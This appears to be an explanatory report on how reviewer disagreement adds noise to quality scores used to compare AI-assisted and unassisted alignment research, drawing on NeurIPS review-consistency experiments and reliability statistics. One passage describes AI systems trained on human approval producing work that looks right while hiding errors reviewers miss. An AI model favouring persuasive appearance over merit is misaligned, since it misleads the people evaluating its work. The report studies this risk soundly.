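# Reviewer disagreement as measurement noise in alignment research quality scores

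## Why alignment research is scored by reviewers, and how their agreement is measured

AI alignment research studies how to build artificial intelligence systems that act as their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether a given system does. It includes experiments on language models, methods for inspecting their internals, and arguments about how future systems might behave. Researchers now do much of this work with AI tools. To learn whether these tools make the research better or worse, someone has to compare two groups of comparable work, called arms, one produced with AI tools and one without. Each piece of work needs a quality score, which is a number that rates it overall or on one aspect.

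A computer can supply that number for some alignment research. For much of the rest, only expert reviewers can supply it, and they often score the same work differently. How much a comparison of the two arms can show depends on the size and causes of those differences.

### What a benchmark can score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compares two human researchers with nine copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 on a problem that can be scored without reviewers. The task was to find better ways to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. Success was measured by the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it reaches the best performance it is capable of. The human researchers spent seven days refining four known methods and reached 0.23. Five days later, the copies of Claude had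 reached 0.97. Anybody with the code can recompute both figures. Anthropic chose the problem because it has a single objective measure, and says that most alignment problems are much less tidy. People still had to inspect the methods. One copy found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and had the strong model give that answer without using the teacher.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, extended the approach to ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The AI agents' best method beat the best idea from experienced human researchers on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results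 and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. They also warn that the result may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise.

These methods don't cover research proposals, for example, because nobody has run the experiment yet and there is no outcome to measure. *TASTE*, a benchmark of judgements on AI safety proposals (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), therefore uses the preferences of human researchers as the right answers. There is also no outcome to measure for an argument that some safety technique will stop working once models can recognise a test.

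Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, sorts alignment research by the tools available for evaluating it. In empirical alignment research, as in ordinary laboratory science, an evaluator can check a claim against experiments, derive predictions from it and run further tests. In conceptual alignment research, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much, so the evaluator can only think the argument through and debate it with others. Carlsmith's examples include threat models, early proposals for supervising AI systems by having them debate each other, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy. The kind of thinking behind the work doesn't affect its category. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because other physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions. Work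 can also change category. Some hypotheses about deceptive AI systems were pure argument when people first proposed them and became testable once models grew capable enough.

The boundary is less firm than the definition suggests. Suppose two laboratories measure how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, and one repeatedly gets about 1 millisecond while the other repeatedly gets about 10. One laboratory may be measuring something else, such as how long the substance takes to clear from the gap between the cells, but somebody has to think of that before anyone can test it. Carlsmith answers that experiments can check such an explanation once somebody has proposed it, which is true but doesn't help a reviewer tell whether a paper has overlooked one. So even on empirical papers, reviewers have to do more than check whether a number went up.

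Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, use a related scale that runs from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree about it. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. They argue that alignment has more fuzzy tasks than research on making AI more capable, where a benchmark usually measures the property of interest directly. Alignment researchers need to know whether a deployed model will take a harmful action that nobody intended, but they cannot safely wait to see, so they use indirect evidence such as behavioural tests and experiments on weaker models. They must then judge how much that evidence reveals about the deployed model.

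### What a score contains

A quality score reflects the reviewer as well as the work. The usual statistical model, which ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, set out for ratings in general, adds up four parts:

score of work *i* from reviewer *j* = overall mean + quality of work *i* + severity of reviewer *j* + residual noise

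Quality here means how far a work is above or below the average work. Severity is a reviewer's tendency to score everything lower or higher than other reviewers do, so the term is negative for a harsh reviewer and positive for a lenient one. Residual noise is the remaining variation, which includes both passing accidents, such as a misread paragraph or a bad afternoon, and lasting preferences, such as a reviewer's fondness for the topic. If each reviewer scores each work only once, the data cannot separate the two, so ten Hove and colleagues put them in one term. The lasting part may be large. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) concludes from earlier research on grant panels that reviewers often differ systematically because they give weight to different aspects of a proposal.

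If the works' quality, the reviewers' severity and the residual noise are unrelated to each other, their variances add up to the variance of the scores. In an invented study of 20 AI-assisted and 20 unassisted works, the variances within each arm are 1 for quality, 0.5 for severity and 1 for residual noise, for a total of 2.5. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the works, so a single review in this study has a reliability of 1/2.5, or 0.4.

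Without scoring noise, the AI-assisted work in this study would average 0.5 points higher in quality than the work in the other arm. This true difference is roughly a third of the average gap between two reviewers scoring the same work, which is about 1.4 points if their errors follow a normal distribution.

### Noise and bias

Severity and residual noise vary from one reviewer to the next, so averaging over many reviewers reduces their effect on the score. Averaging does not reduce bias, which is an error that reviewers share.

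In the theory behind the equation, "quality" means the true score, which ten Hove and colleagues explain is the score one would expect over many independent repetitions of the measurement. For research, that amounts to the average verdict of everyone qualified to review it. If they all make the same mistake, it becomes part of the quality term and of the true difference between the arms. Removing noise therefore brings a study closer to the collective opinion of the field, which may be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence. A panel of those physicists might have agreed closely about a paper that relied on it.

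They use the term "hard-to-supervise" only for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed in this way. Many fuzzy tasks are not hard to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule. When a task is hard to supervise, reviewers' disagreement understates their error, because it shows only the part of the error that differs between them.

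A bias that affects both arms of a comparison equally cancels in the difference, but a bias that favours one arm distorts the result. Bowkis and colleagues describe a mechanism that could favour one arm. Developers train AI systems on human approval, which pushes the systems towards output that looks right to human judges, and the errors that survive are disproportionately the ones reviewers miss. Their argument concerns research by AI agents, but the same pressure could affect passages that an AI tool contributes to a human paper. In the invented study, the true difference of 0.5 might then consist of 0.2 points of merit and 0.3 points of persuasive appearance, and adding a thousand reviewers of the same kind would not separate the two.

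Researchers measure agreement between reviewers because they usually lack a better way to check the scores. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, observe that testing scores directly would require a "gold standard" of success, which often doesn't exist because success lies too far in the future or people cannot agree on what it would be. Both obstacles apply to alignment research. Researchers can measure agreement now, and it matters because scores that are mostly noise are of little use even if they are unbiased.

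### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of works on which two reviewers reach the same verdict. It suits yes-or-no decisions, such as those of the two committees that the machine learning conference NeurIPS has on occasion set to judge the same papers. Suppose two reviewers each sort 20 works into sound and flawed:

| | B: sound | B: flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
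| A: sound | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| A: flawed | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

Reviewers A and B both call 8 of the 20 works sound and 5 flawed, so they agree on 13 works, or 65 per cent. Some of this agreement is expected by chance. Reviewer A calls 60 per cent of the works sound and reviewer B 55 per cent. If each assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, both would say "sound" for 0.60 × 0.55 = 33 per cent of the works and "flawed" for 0.40 × 0.45 = 18 per cent, for a total agreement of 51 per cent.

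Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance divided by the largest amount of agreement beyond chance that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.65 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.29

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than luck. Correcting for luck matters most when one verdict dominates. Two reviewers who each call a random 90 per cent of works sound will agree 82 per cent of the time. But when nearly every work gets the same verdict, kappa can be low even for careful reviewers.

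Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction to larger panels, to works with missing reviews and to numerical scores, where a gap of one point should count for less than a gap of five. The Unjournal commissions evaluations of research and asks for scores as well as comments. In *Unjournal data update*, Reinstein (2025) calculated alpha for 95 Unjournal evaluations of 49 papers. Alpha was 0.52 for the overall rating, 0.54 for methods, 0.19 for contribution to knowledge and 0.03 for openness and replicability. Most evaluators had judged only one or two papers, too few for Reinstein to estimate how harshly each evaluator scored.

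Correlation is commonly used to measure agreement between numerical scores, but it ignores differences in reviewers' severity. If reviewer A gives three works 5, 6 and 7 points and reviewer B gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though B scores each work two points lower. A work assigned to B instead of A would therefore look two points worse.

Studies most often report reliability as an intraclass correlation, which can include severity or leave it out. It is the variance due to the works divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to error. Ten Hove and colleagues distinguish a consistency version, which counts only residual noise as error, from an agreement version, which also counts severity. For the three works above, consistency is 1 and agreement is one third. The form also depends on whether each work has its own reviewers or all works share a panel,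 and on whether the result describes one review or an average of several. *Intraclass correlations* (1979), the classic paper on the subject, distinguished six forms. According to ten Hove and colleagues, the choice of coefficient can change the reliability rating of the same data from "poor" to "almost perfect".

The right version depends on how reviewers are assigned. When one panel scores all 40 works of the invented study, a harsh member lowers both arms' scores by the same amount, so the consistency version applies. When every work goes to different reviewers, as is usual at conferences and journals, differences in severity add to the error, and the agreement version gives the right figure, 0.4.

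Pairwise agreement does not use a rating scale. It is the share of pairs of works for which two reviewers prefer the same one, and Baig and colleagues report their results in this form. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so 60 per cent is only 10 percentage points better than chance.

In the invented study, these measures give quite different results for the same reviewers. The figures below assume normal distributions and apply within one arm. For the last two rows, reviewers call a work sound if they score it above the overall average.

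| Measure | Value in the invented study |
|---|---|
| Correlation between two reviewers who score every work | 0.50 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency, one review | 0.50 |
| Intraclass correlation, agreement, one review | 0.40 |
| Pairwise agreement, both reviewers scoring both works | 67% |
| Percentage agreement on sound or flawed | 63% |
| Cohen's kappa on the same verdicts | 0.26 |

These reviewers are just as careful in one row as in the next. But a reader who sees "67 per cent agreement" in one paper and "a kappa of 0.26" in another could easily conclude that reviewers disagree more in the second field.

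Published figures suggest that 0.4 is a realistic and slightly generous reliability for one review. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites a meta-analysis by Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel of 48 studies of journal reviewing, which found a mean intraclass correlation of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17. Much of this gap probably comes from using different measures, since an intraclass correlation of 0.34 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.22 when reviewers pass half the works. For grant proposals, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* reports that the correlation between reviewers is often between 0.2 and 0.4.

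### Why reliability depends on the works

Reliability depends on the works as well as the reviewers, because the variance in quality among the works appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula. In the invented study, the reviewers' severity and noise contribute 1.5 points of variance, and reliability is 0.4. If the same reviewers scored works that differed less, with a quality variance of 0.25, reliability would drop to 0.25/1.75, or 0.14. It would rise to 4/5.5, or 0.73, if they scored a mix of excellent and very poor papers with a quality variance of 4.

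Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, used this point to reinterpret a mock review of 25 proposals, all of them good, that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already funded. The estimated reliability was exactly zero, which later writers cited as proof that peer review is arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues analysed two sets of scores that cover the whole range of submissions: 72 proposals to a programme reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, and 2,076 applications to the NIH. The reliability of a single review was 0.37 in the first set and 0.34 in the second. The estimate fell when they kept only the best-rated proposals, and it was practically zero when they kept less than about three quarters of the total.

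That drop is larger than a narrower range of quality alone would cause. If quality follows a normal distribution, keeping the 74 per cent of proposals with the highest true quality would reduce a reliability of 0.37 to about 0.24, still well above zero. But Erosheva and colleagues ranked the proposals by the same scores whose agreement they then measured, so the cut removed lucky and unlucky scores along with differences in merit. They also note that with only two or three reviews per proposal, the standard estimation methods can return exactly zero even when the proposals differ in quality. Bayesian methods avoid this problem.

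The opposite happens when a study pools works from very different sources. In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior*, nine experts rated 60 answers, 20 from each of three sources. The intraclass correlation was 0.93 across all the answers and lower within each source, where the answers were more alike. The experts distinguished the sources far more consistently than they ranked the answers within any one source.

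The Unjournal's figures for separate research areas fit the same pattern, though they cover very few papers. In the area where overall ratings varied most, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, Reinstein found an alpha of 0.88 across five papers. In global health, where the standard deviation was about 10 points, alpha was almost exactly zero across 12 papers. That result does not justify concluding that global health experts cannot judge research.

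This means that a reliability figure from one set of papers often doesn't apply to the set used to compare AI-assisted and unassisted work. A panel with a reliability of 0.4 on all submissions to a conference may have a much lower one on 40 polished papers from strong groups. Pooling the two arms can also make reviewers look better at judging quality than they are. If the average gap between the arms were 3 points instead of 0.5, the reliability of one review over all 40 works would be 0.68, although the reviewers would be no better at telling apart two works from the same arm. Reliability within each arm is more informative to report.

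### Averaging several reviews

Since noise differs between reviewers, the obvious remedy is to collect more reviews of each work and average them. The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, gives the reliability of an average of *k* reviews from the reliability of one:

reliability of *k* reviews = *k* × *R* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *R*), where *R* is the reliability of one review

It follows directly from the variances. Averaging leaves the variance of quality as it was and divides the variance of the error by *k*. For the invented study, with new reviewers for every work, that gives 1/(1 + 1.5/*k*):

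| Reviews per work | Reliability of the average | Reviews needed for 40 works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 80 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 120 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 240 |
| 14 | 0.90 | 560 |

The first few extra reviews bring most of the gain in reliability. Going from one review to three adds 0.27, while going from six to fourteen adds 0.10 and requires 320 more expert readings. If the same three people review all 40 works, differences in their severity no longer affect the ranking. The reliability of a single review is then the consistency figure of 0.5, and the average of the three reaches 0.75.

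Reported figures follow the same arithmetic. In the two sets of grant scores, averaging three reviews raises reliability from 0.37 to 0.64 in one and from 0.34 to 0.61 in the other. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* reports the reliability of a single rating and of an average of three for answers about recovery from spinal surgery. Reliability rises from 0.25 to 0.50 for accuracy but only from 0.15 to 0.35 for relevance, and the paper describes its comparison of the language models on relevance as provisional.

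The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are unrelated, but reviewers who share training or a prejudice may make related errors. Reinstein points out that two evaluators' scores can correlate because both misread the paper in the same way. The intraclass correlation counts this shared misreading as a real difference between works, so *R* is too high even before averaging. Adding reviewers then moves the calculated reliability towards 1 without reducing the shared error. Bartoš and Martinková treat the rates of wrong selections that they derive from reliability as a lower bound, because scores that agree can still measure the wrong thing and so cause further mistakes that agreement figures don't measure.

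## What repeated conference reviewing shows about noise

Most reliability figures come from comparing reviewers within a single review process. Running the whole process twice on the same papers and comparing the results shows the noise more directly. The NeurIPS conference did this in 2014 and 2021.

### The 2014 experiment

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the experiment they ran as the conference's programme chairs. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random, divided the reviewers into two committees, also at random, and had both committees judge the chosen papers independently. In each committee a paper had at least three reviewers and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews and helps to decide whether the conference accepts the paper. Four papers dropped out along the way, which left 166:

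| | Committee 1: accept | Committee 1: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2: accept | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2: reject | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers (22 + 21), or 25.9 per cent, which was roughly what people had expected. Cortes had predicted 25 per cent and Lawrence 20, and the median guess in a public forecasting contest was around 30.

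Disagreement was surprisingly high among the accepted papers. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that committee 1 accepted, and committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that committee 2 accepted. The other committee would therefore have reversed 43 of the 87 acceptances, or 49 per cent. With a different draw of reviewers, about half the papers at the conference would have been different.

The committees in this table agreed on 123 of 166 papers, or 74.1 per cent. Committee 1 accepted 25.9 per cent of the papers and committee 2 accepted 26.5 per cent. If they had assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, both would have accepted about 7 per cent of the papers and both would have rejected about 54 per cent, so they would have agreed on 61.3 per cent by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or about 0.33.

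The estimate of one half is rough because each committee accepted only about 40 papers. Cortes and Lawrence calculate that a rerun might keep anywhere from 38 per cent to a little over 60 per cent of the accepted papers. The correlation between the two committees' average scores is a steadier figure because it is based on all 166 papers. After an adjustment for reviewers' severity, it was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065.

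### The 2021 repeat

By 2021 the conference had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers believed that this had made reviewing more arbitrary. That year's programme chairs repeated the experiment with five times as many papers. As Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, they again chose 10 per cent of submissions at random. They assigned each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split these people at random into two committees, each with its own copy of the paper. Neither committee knew that a second copy existed. Authors learned of it just before they saw their reviews, and the organisers asked them to respond to each set separately. The conference accepted any paper that either committee recommended, unless the other had found a fatal flaw.

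Of 882 papers, both committees accepted 99, exactly one accepted 203, and neither accepted 580, including 118 that authors withdrew after reading the reviews. The committees therefore disagreed on 23.0 per cent of the papers, and a rerun would have changed 50.6 per cent of the acceptances. Kappa was 0.345. The committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 in the initial reviews and 0.586 in the final ones. These results are close to those from 2014. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that the conference's growth had made the process noisier.

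The design's one weakness was that some authors wrote careful replies only for the copy with the better scores, and for 50 papers they commented on that copy alone. This may have made the two copies' outcomes differ more than they would have under two ordinary reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues think this behaviour may also explain why the committees accepted only 22.7 per cent of the duplicated papers, against 25.8 per cent of the others.

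### Why 23 per cent and half the list are the same result

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, which can be reported as disagreement on 23 per cent of papers or as a change in half the accepted papers. A reader given the first figure will probably think the process works tolerably well, but the same reader may think it is close to a lottery when given the second.

Each of those papers has one acceptance, which the other committee would reverse. The committees made 206 and 195 acceptances, 401 in total, so the reversals are 203/401, or 50.6 per cent. In general:

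share of accepted papers that would change = disagreement rate / (2 × acceptance rate)

For 2021 that is 0.230 / (2 × 0.227), or about 0.51. The same 203 papers make up only 14.9 per cent of the 1,363 rejections and withdrawals, because these far outnumbered acceptances.

Neither percentage means much without the acceptance rate. Two committees that each accepted a random 22.7 per cent of papers would disagree on 35.1 per cent of them, and 77.3 per cent of the acceptances would change. The real committees' figures were both about 35 per cent lower than these chance levels. That reduction is kappa expressed as a percentage, apart from a tiny correction for the committees' slightly different acceptance rates.

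Area chairs had marked which decisions could go up or down a level, so Beygelzimer and colleagues could also work out what would have happened at a stricter or more generous conference. The top row of this table counts only the papers that a committee picked for a talk (an "oral" or "spotlight"):

| Share of papers accepted | Committees disagree on | Accepted papers that would change | Improvement over chance |
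|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 5.4% | 89% | 8% |
| 16.0% | 20.3% | 63% | 25% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 23.0% | 51% | 35% |
| 34.4% | 29.4% | 43% | 35% |

Disagreement is lowest in the top row, where the choice of papers is most arbitrary. One committee picked 29 papers for talks and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Disagreement is still low because both committees passed over nearly all the other papers.

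Some of this follows from the threshold alone. If average scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.586 between committees, then committees that accept 22.7 per cent of papers should disagree on about 22 per cent and reverse about 49 per cent of each other's acceptances. That is almost exactly what happened. So the same amount of noise again produces both a respectable-sounding correlation of nearly 0.6 and an accepted list that is half luck. At an acceptance rate of 3.1 per cent, the same calculation gives 74 per cent reversals, fewer than the 89 per cent observed. The sample is small, but Beygelzimer and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference: chairs choose talks partly for their interest to a broad audience, which may be more subjective than quality.

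The pattern also appears in grant reviewing. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* applied a hypothetical funding line to scores from pairs of reviewers. Pairs agreed on 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones, and more expert pairs agreed no more often.

### What caused the splits

After the 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues contacted the chairs of the 203 papers on which the two committees had disagreed, showed them the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. They received answers about 99 papers, but heard from both committees' chairs for only 18 of them. In 48 per cent of the answers, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. One chair described this as "noise on the decision frontier" and said one committee had felt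 a little more generous that day. In 45 per cent the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7 per cent the chair thought the other committee had been right.

Apart from borderline cases, chairs described two kinds of disagreement. In some cases, both committees knew the same facts but disagreed about how valuable the contribution was or how serious its limitations were. In others, one committee had noticed something the other missed, such as a wrong proof, a flaw in the method or earlier work that had already done much the same thing. A better-informed reviewer could settle a disagreement over a wrong proof, but might not settle one over the value of a contribution. Both kinds count as residual noise in a reliability figure.

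The chairs' markings give another estimate of how much of the disagreement was borderline. The disagreement rate falls from 23.0 to 16.0 per cent if a rejection that "could be bumped up" counts as consistent with a plain acceptance, and an acceptance that could be bumped down counts as consistent with a rejection, so most of the disagreement remains. On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite conclusions.

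### Agreement and later citations

The committees can agree and still be wrong, and Cortes and Lawrence argue that more agreement is not always better. If reviewers make mistakes, varied mistakes may do less harm than shared ones, because a shared prejudice would reject the same kind of paper every time.

They had no true ranking to test the committees against, so they used citation counts from seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the average quality score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two accepted papers. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

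Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations are a crude measure of merit. The accepted papers also covered a narrow range of scores, which tends to lower correlations as well as reliability. Still, the result is relevant to any study in which all the work is fairly good, because scores may then be poor predictors of which work will matter later.

The same caution applies to *APRES* (2026), the most recent test built on the NeurIPS design, which used language models in place of human reviewers. It found that accept and reject decisions were more consistent between different models, and between two runs of the same model, than between human committees. Agreement was highest between models from the same family. Models from one developer probably share training data and tendencies, which lead them to make some of the same errors. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that their decisions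 are correct.

### Estimating the noise from one round of reviews

Repeating the review of hundreds of papers takes a lot of work. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, counts the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements of how often new reviewers would change a decision. Huang tries to estimate the same quantity from ordinary public scores, using 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, another large machine learning conference.

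The method models scoring much like the equation given earlier, with cut-off points that turn each reviewer's impression into one of the scores on the form. The reliability of one review, measured on the scale of those impressions, ranged from 0.38 in 2021 to 0.58 in 2017. The data do not identify reviewers, so differences in their severity count as noise.

Huang then fitted a rule that predicts the real decisions from a paper's average score and the spread of its scores. A simulation draws two imaginary committees for each paper, generates their scores, applies the rule and records whether the decisions match. With the number of reviewers that ICLR used each year, the committees disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of papers.

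To check the method, Huang compared its results for ICLR 2021 with the NeurIPS experiment of the same year. The method covers only papers that reached a decision, and excluding the 118 withdrawn papers raises the NeurIPS disagreement rate from 23.0 to 26.6 per cent (203 of 764). At the same acceptance rate, the simulation gave 24.0 per cent with three reviewers per committee and 21.9 per cent with four. Only the three-reviewer result is compatible with the experiment, given the experiment's margin of error. The NeurIPS organisers did not state how many reviewers each committee had, but public records of the reviews suggest there were four. The method therefore probably underestimates disagreement.

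Huang suggests two reasons why the model produces less disagreement than the experiment. ICLR publishes scores only after reviewers have read each other's comments, which may have moved their scores closer together. The model treats that convergence as agreement about quality, although a separate committee would have converged on different scores. The model's decision rule also has no randomness, whereas two area chairs can treat the same scores differently. When Huang added randomness to the rule, disagreement with four reviewers per paper rose to 25.7 per cent, within the experiment's margin of error.

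The NeurIPS experiment rules out reviewers who are much more reliable than Huang's model estimates, but not reviewers who are much less reliable. When Huang set the reliability of a review to 0.7, disagreement fell to 11.5 per cent, far below the NeurIPS result. With a reliability of 0.2 it was 25.6 per cent, which fits that result. Huang also split the real reviewers of 18,740 papers into pairs, and their disagreement almost matched the model's (29.6 per cent against 29.4). This is weak evidence for the model, because Huang had fitted it to those same scores.

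### Has reviewing become noisier?

In Huang's simulation, which uses two-reviewer committees in every year, disagreement rises from 23.0 per cent in 2017 to 30.3 per cent in 2025, or by about 0.62 percentage points a year. Submissions grew 24-fold over the period, so reviewer overwork is a possible explanation.

But much of the rise probably comes from leaving withdrawn papers out of the simulation. Their share of the data grew from zero in 2017 to 25.3 per cent in 2025. Most had poor scores, so almost any two committees would have rejected them. Excluding them removes easy cases of agreement and leaves papers that are harder to separate, even if reviewers judge exactly as before. When Huang put the withdrawn papers back, the rise shrank to 0.21 points a year, so about two-thirds of it came from the change in the pool. The remaining rise disappears without 2017, which is the smallest year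 and the only one with no recorded withdrawals. Reliability shows no clear trend either.

Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, reach a different conclusion using data from the same conference. They divided the spread of each paper's scores by the square root of the number of reviews to get the noise in the average, and found that this noise grew slightly as the conference grew. But ICLR changed its rating scale during these years, which may explain the increase. When reviewers could give any whole number from 1 to 10 (2017 to 2019, and 2021), the typical spread was between 0.096 and 0.112 of the length of the scale. From 2022 they could choose only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so a difference of one step often counted as two points, and the spread jumped to 0.131. It then stayed between 0.131 and 0.136 through 2025 while submissions more than tripled.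 The spread was highest in 2020, at 0.155, when the scale had only four values (1, 3, 6 and 8). Tang and colleagues set that year aside as a pandemic outlier.

A coarse scale also discards information. When Huang converted the 2021 scores to the four-value scale used in 2020 and refitted the model, the reliability estimate lost about two-fifths of its precision.

### Other conferences, journals and grants

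In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between human reviewers as a benchmark for an AI model that predicts scientists' preferences. They collected reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, mostly in computer science, and compared pairs of papers within each conference. They checked how often the second-listed reviewers of two papers preferred the same paper as the first-listed reviewers, and repeated this for many other choices of list position. Leaving out ties, the reviewers agreed 61.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

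The two papers in a pair usually have different reviewers, so one harsh reviewer can reverse their order. This makes the figure lower than it would be if the same two people had read both papers. If scores are normally distributed, 61 per cent corresponds to a reliability of about 0.34 for one review.

People who know the papers thoroughly do not agree much more often than reviewers do. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that, in a survey accompanying the 2021 experiment, co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed about the order roughly a third of the time. Papers from one group may be close in quality, which makes them harder to rank, but careless reading is unlikely to explain disagreement between people who wrote the papers.

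*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) is still the largest summary for journals, covering 19,443 manuscripts. It is the source of the averages given earlier, 0.34 for the intraclass correlation and 0.17 for kappa. The larger studies tended to find lower reliability, and weighting the studies mainly by size lowers the 0.34 average to 0.23. Bornmann and colleagues even call studies that report high agreement less credible. However, one step in their calculation probably makes the 0.34 average too low. It squares nine of the 44 coefficients behind that average, although these nine are plain correlations between reviewers and already estimate the reliability of one review.

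*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that journal reviewing looks unreliable in large part because studies measure agreement with kappa, and it recommends alternatives such as Kilem Gwet's coefficient. For the NeurIPS 2021 decisions, Gwet's coefficient is about 0.65, nearly twice kappa, because it assumes much less agreement by chance when most papers get the same verdict. The many papers that both committees rejected therefore count for more. Kappa is more useful for judging whether reviewers can pick out the best work.

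Grant reviewers agree about as little as conference reviewers. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 across nine programmes of the US National Science Foundation, and of 0.38 to 0.55 across six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund. These figures measure the reliability of averages of several ratings. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analysed the Austrian data, which contain 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals, or 2.8 per proposal. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single Austrian review would have a reliability between about 0.18 and 0.30.

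The best-known result on grants is the estimate of zero discussed earlier, from Pier and colleagues' 2018 study of NIH applications. It applies only to a narrow group of strong proposals.

Nobody has found a simple characteristic of reviewers that explains the disagreement. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to test factors including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other. Several had statistically detectable effects, but most of these were small.

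The table gives the main results as the reliability of one review. The NeurIPS values come from applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse to the correlation between committee averages. The 2021 value is a range because the number of reviewers is uncertain.

| Setting | Reliability of one review |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, three reviewers, adjusted for severity | about 0.29 |
| NeurIPS 2021, four or three reviewers | 0.26 or 0.32 |
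| ICLR 2017–2025, estimated from final scores | 0.38 to 0.58 |
| 46 conferences, from pairwise agreement | about 0.34 |
| Journals, average of 44 coefficients | 0.34 (0.23 if weighted mainly by size) |
| Austrian Science Fund, by research area | about 0.18 to 0.30 |
| US grant proposals, full range of submissions | 0.34 and 0.37 |

ICLR's figures are the highest, perhaps partly because they compare reviewers who could revise their scores after reading each other's reviews. The 46-conference figure includes ICLR, so the same is true of at least part of it. Reviewers at NeurIPS 2021 could also revise their scores, but that figure compares two committees that never spoke to each other.

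### What carries over to alignment research

Neither the 23 per cent figure nor the finding that half the accepted list changed applies directly to a comparison of AI-assisted and unassisted alignment research, because both depend on an acceptance threshold, and a study that averages quality scores in each arm has none. A small difference in opinion can flip the decision on a borderline paper but barely moves an average. Conversely, if one committee gives a paper 2 out of 10 and another gives it 5, both may reject it. The experiment would count that as agreement, but a study of scores would have to account for the 3-point gap.

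Conference decisions also follow a discussion, a step missing from a study that collects independent scores. In 2021, at least, the two committees' final scores correlated hardly better than their initial ones.

The correlations between committee averages are more useful because they concern the scores themselves. They imply a reliability of roughly 0.3 for one review, somewhat lower than the 0.4 in the invented study of 40 works. With a quality variance of 1, the error variance in a single score would be about 2.3 instead of 1.5. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 9 to 12 reviews per work instead of 6.

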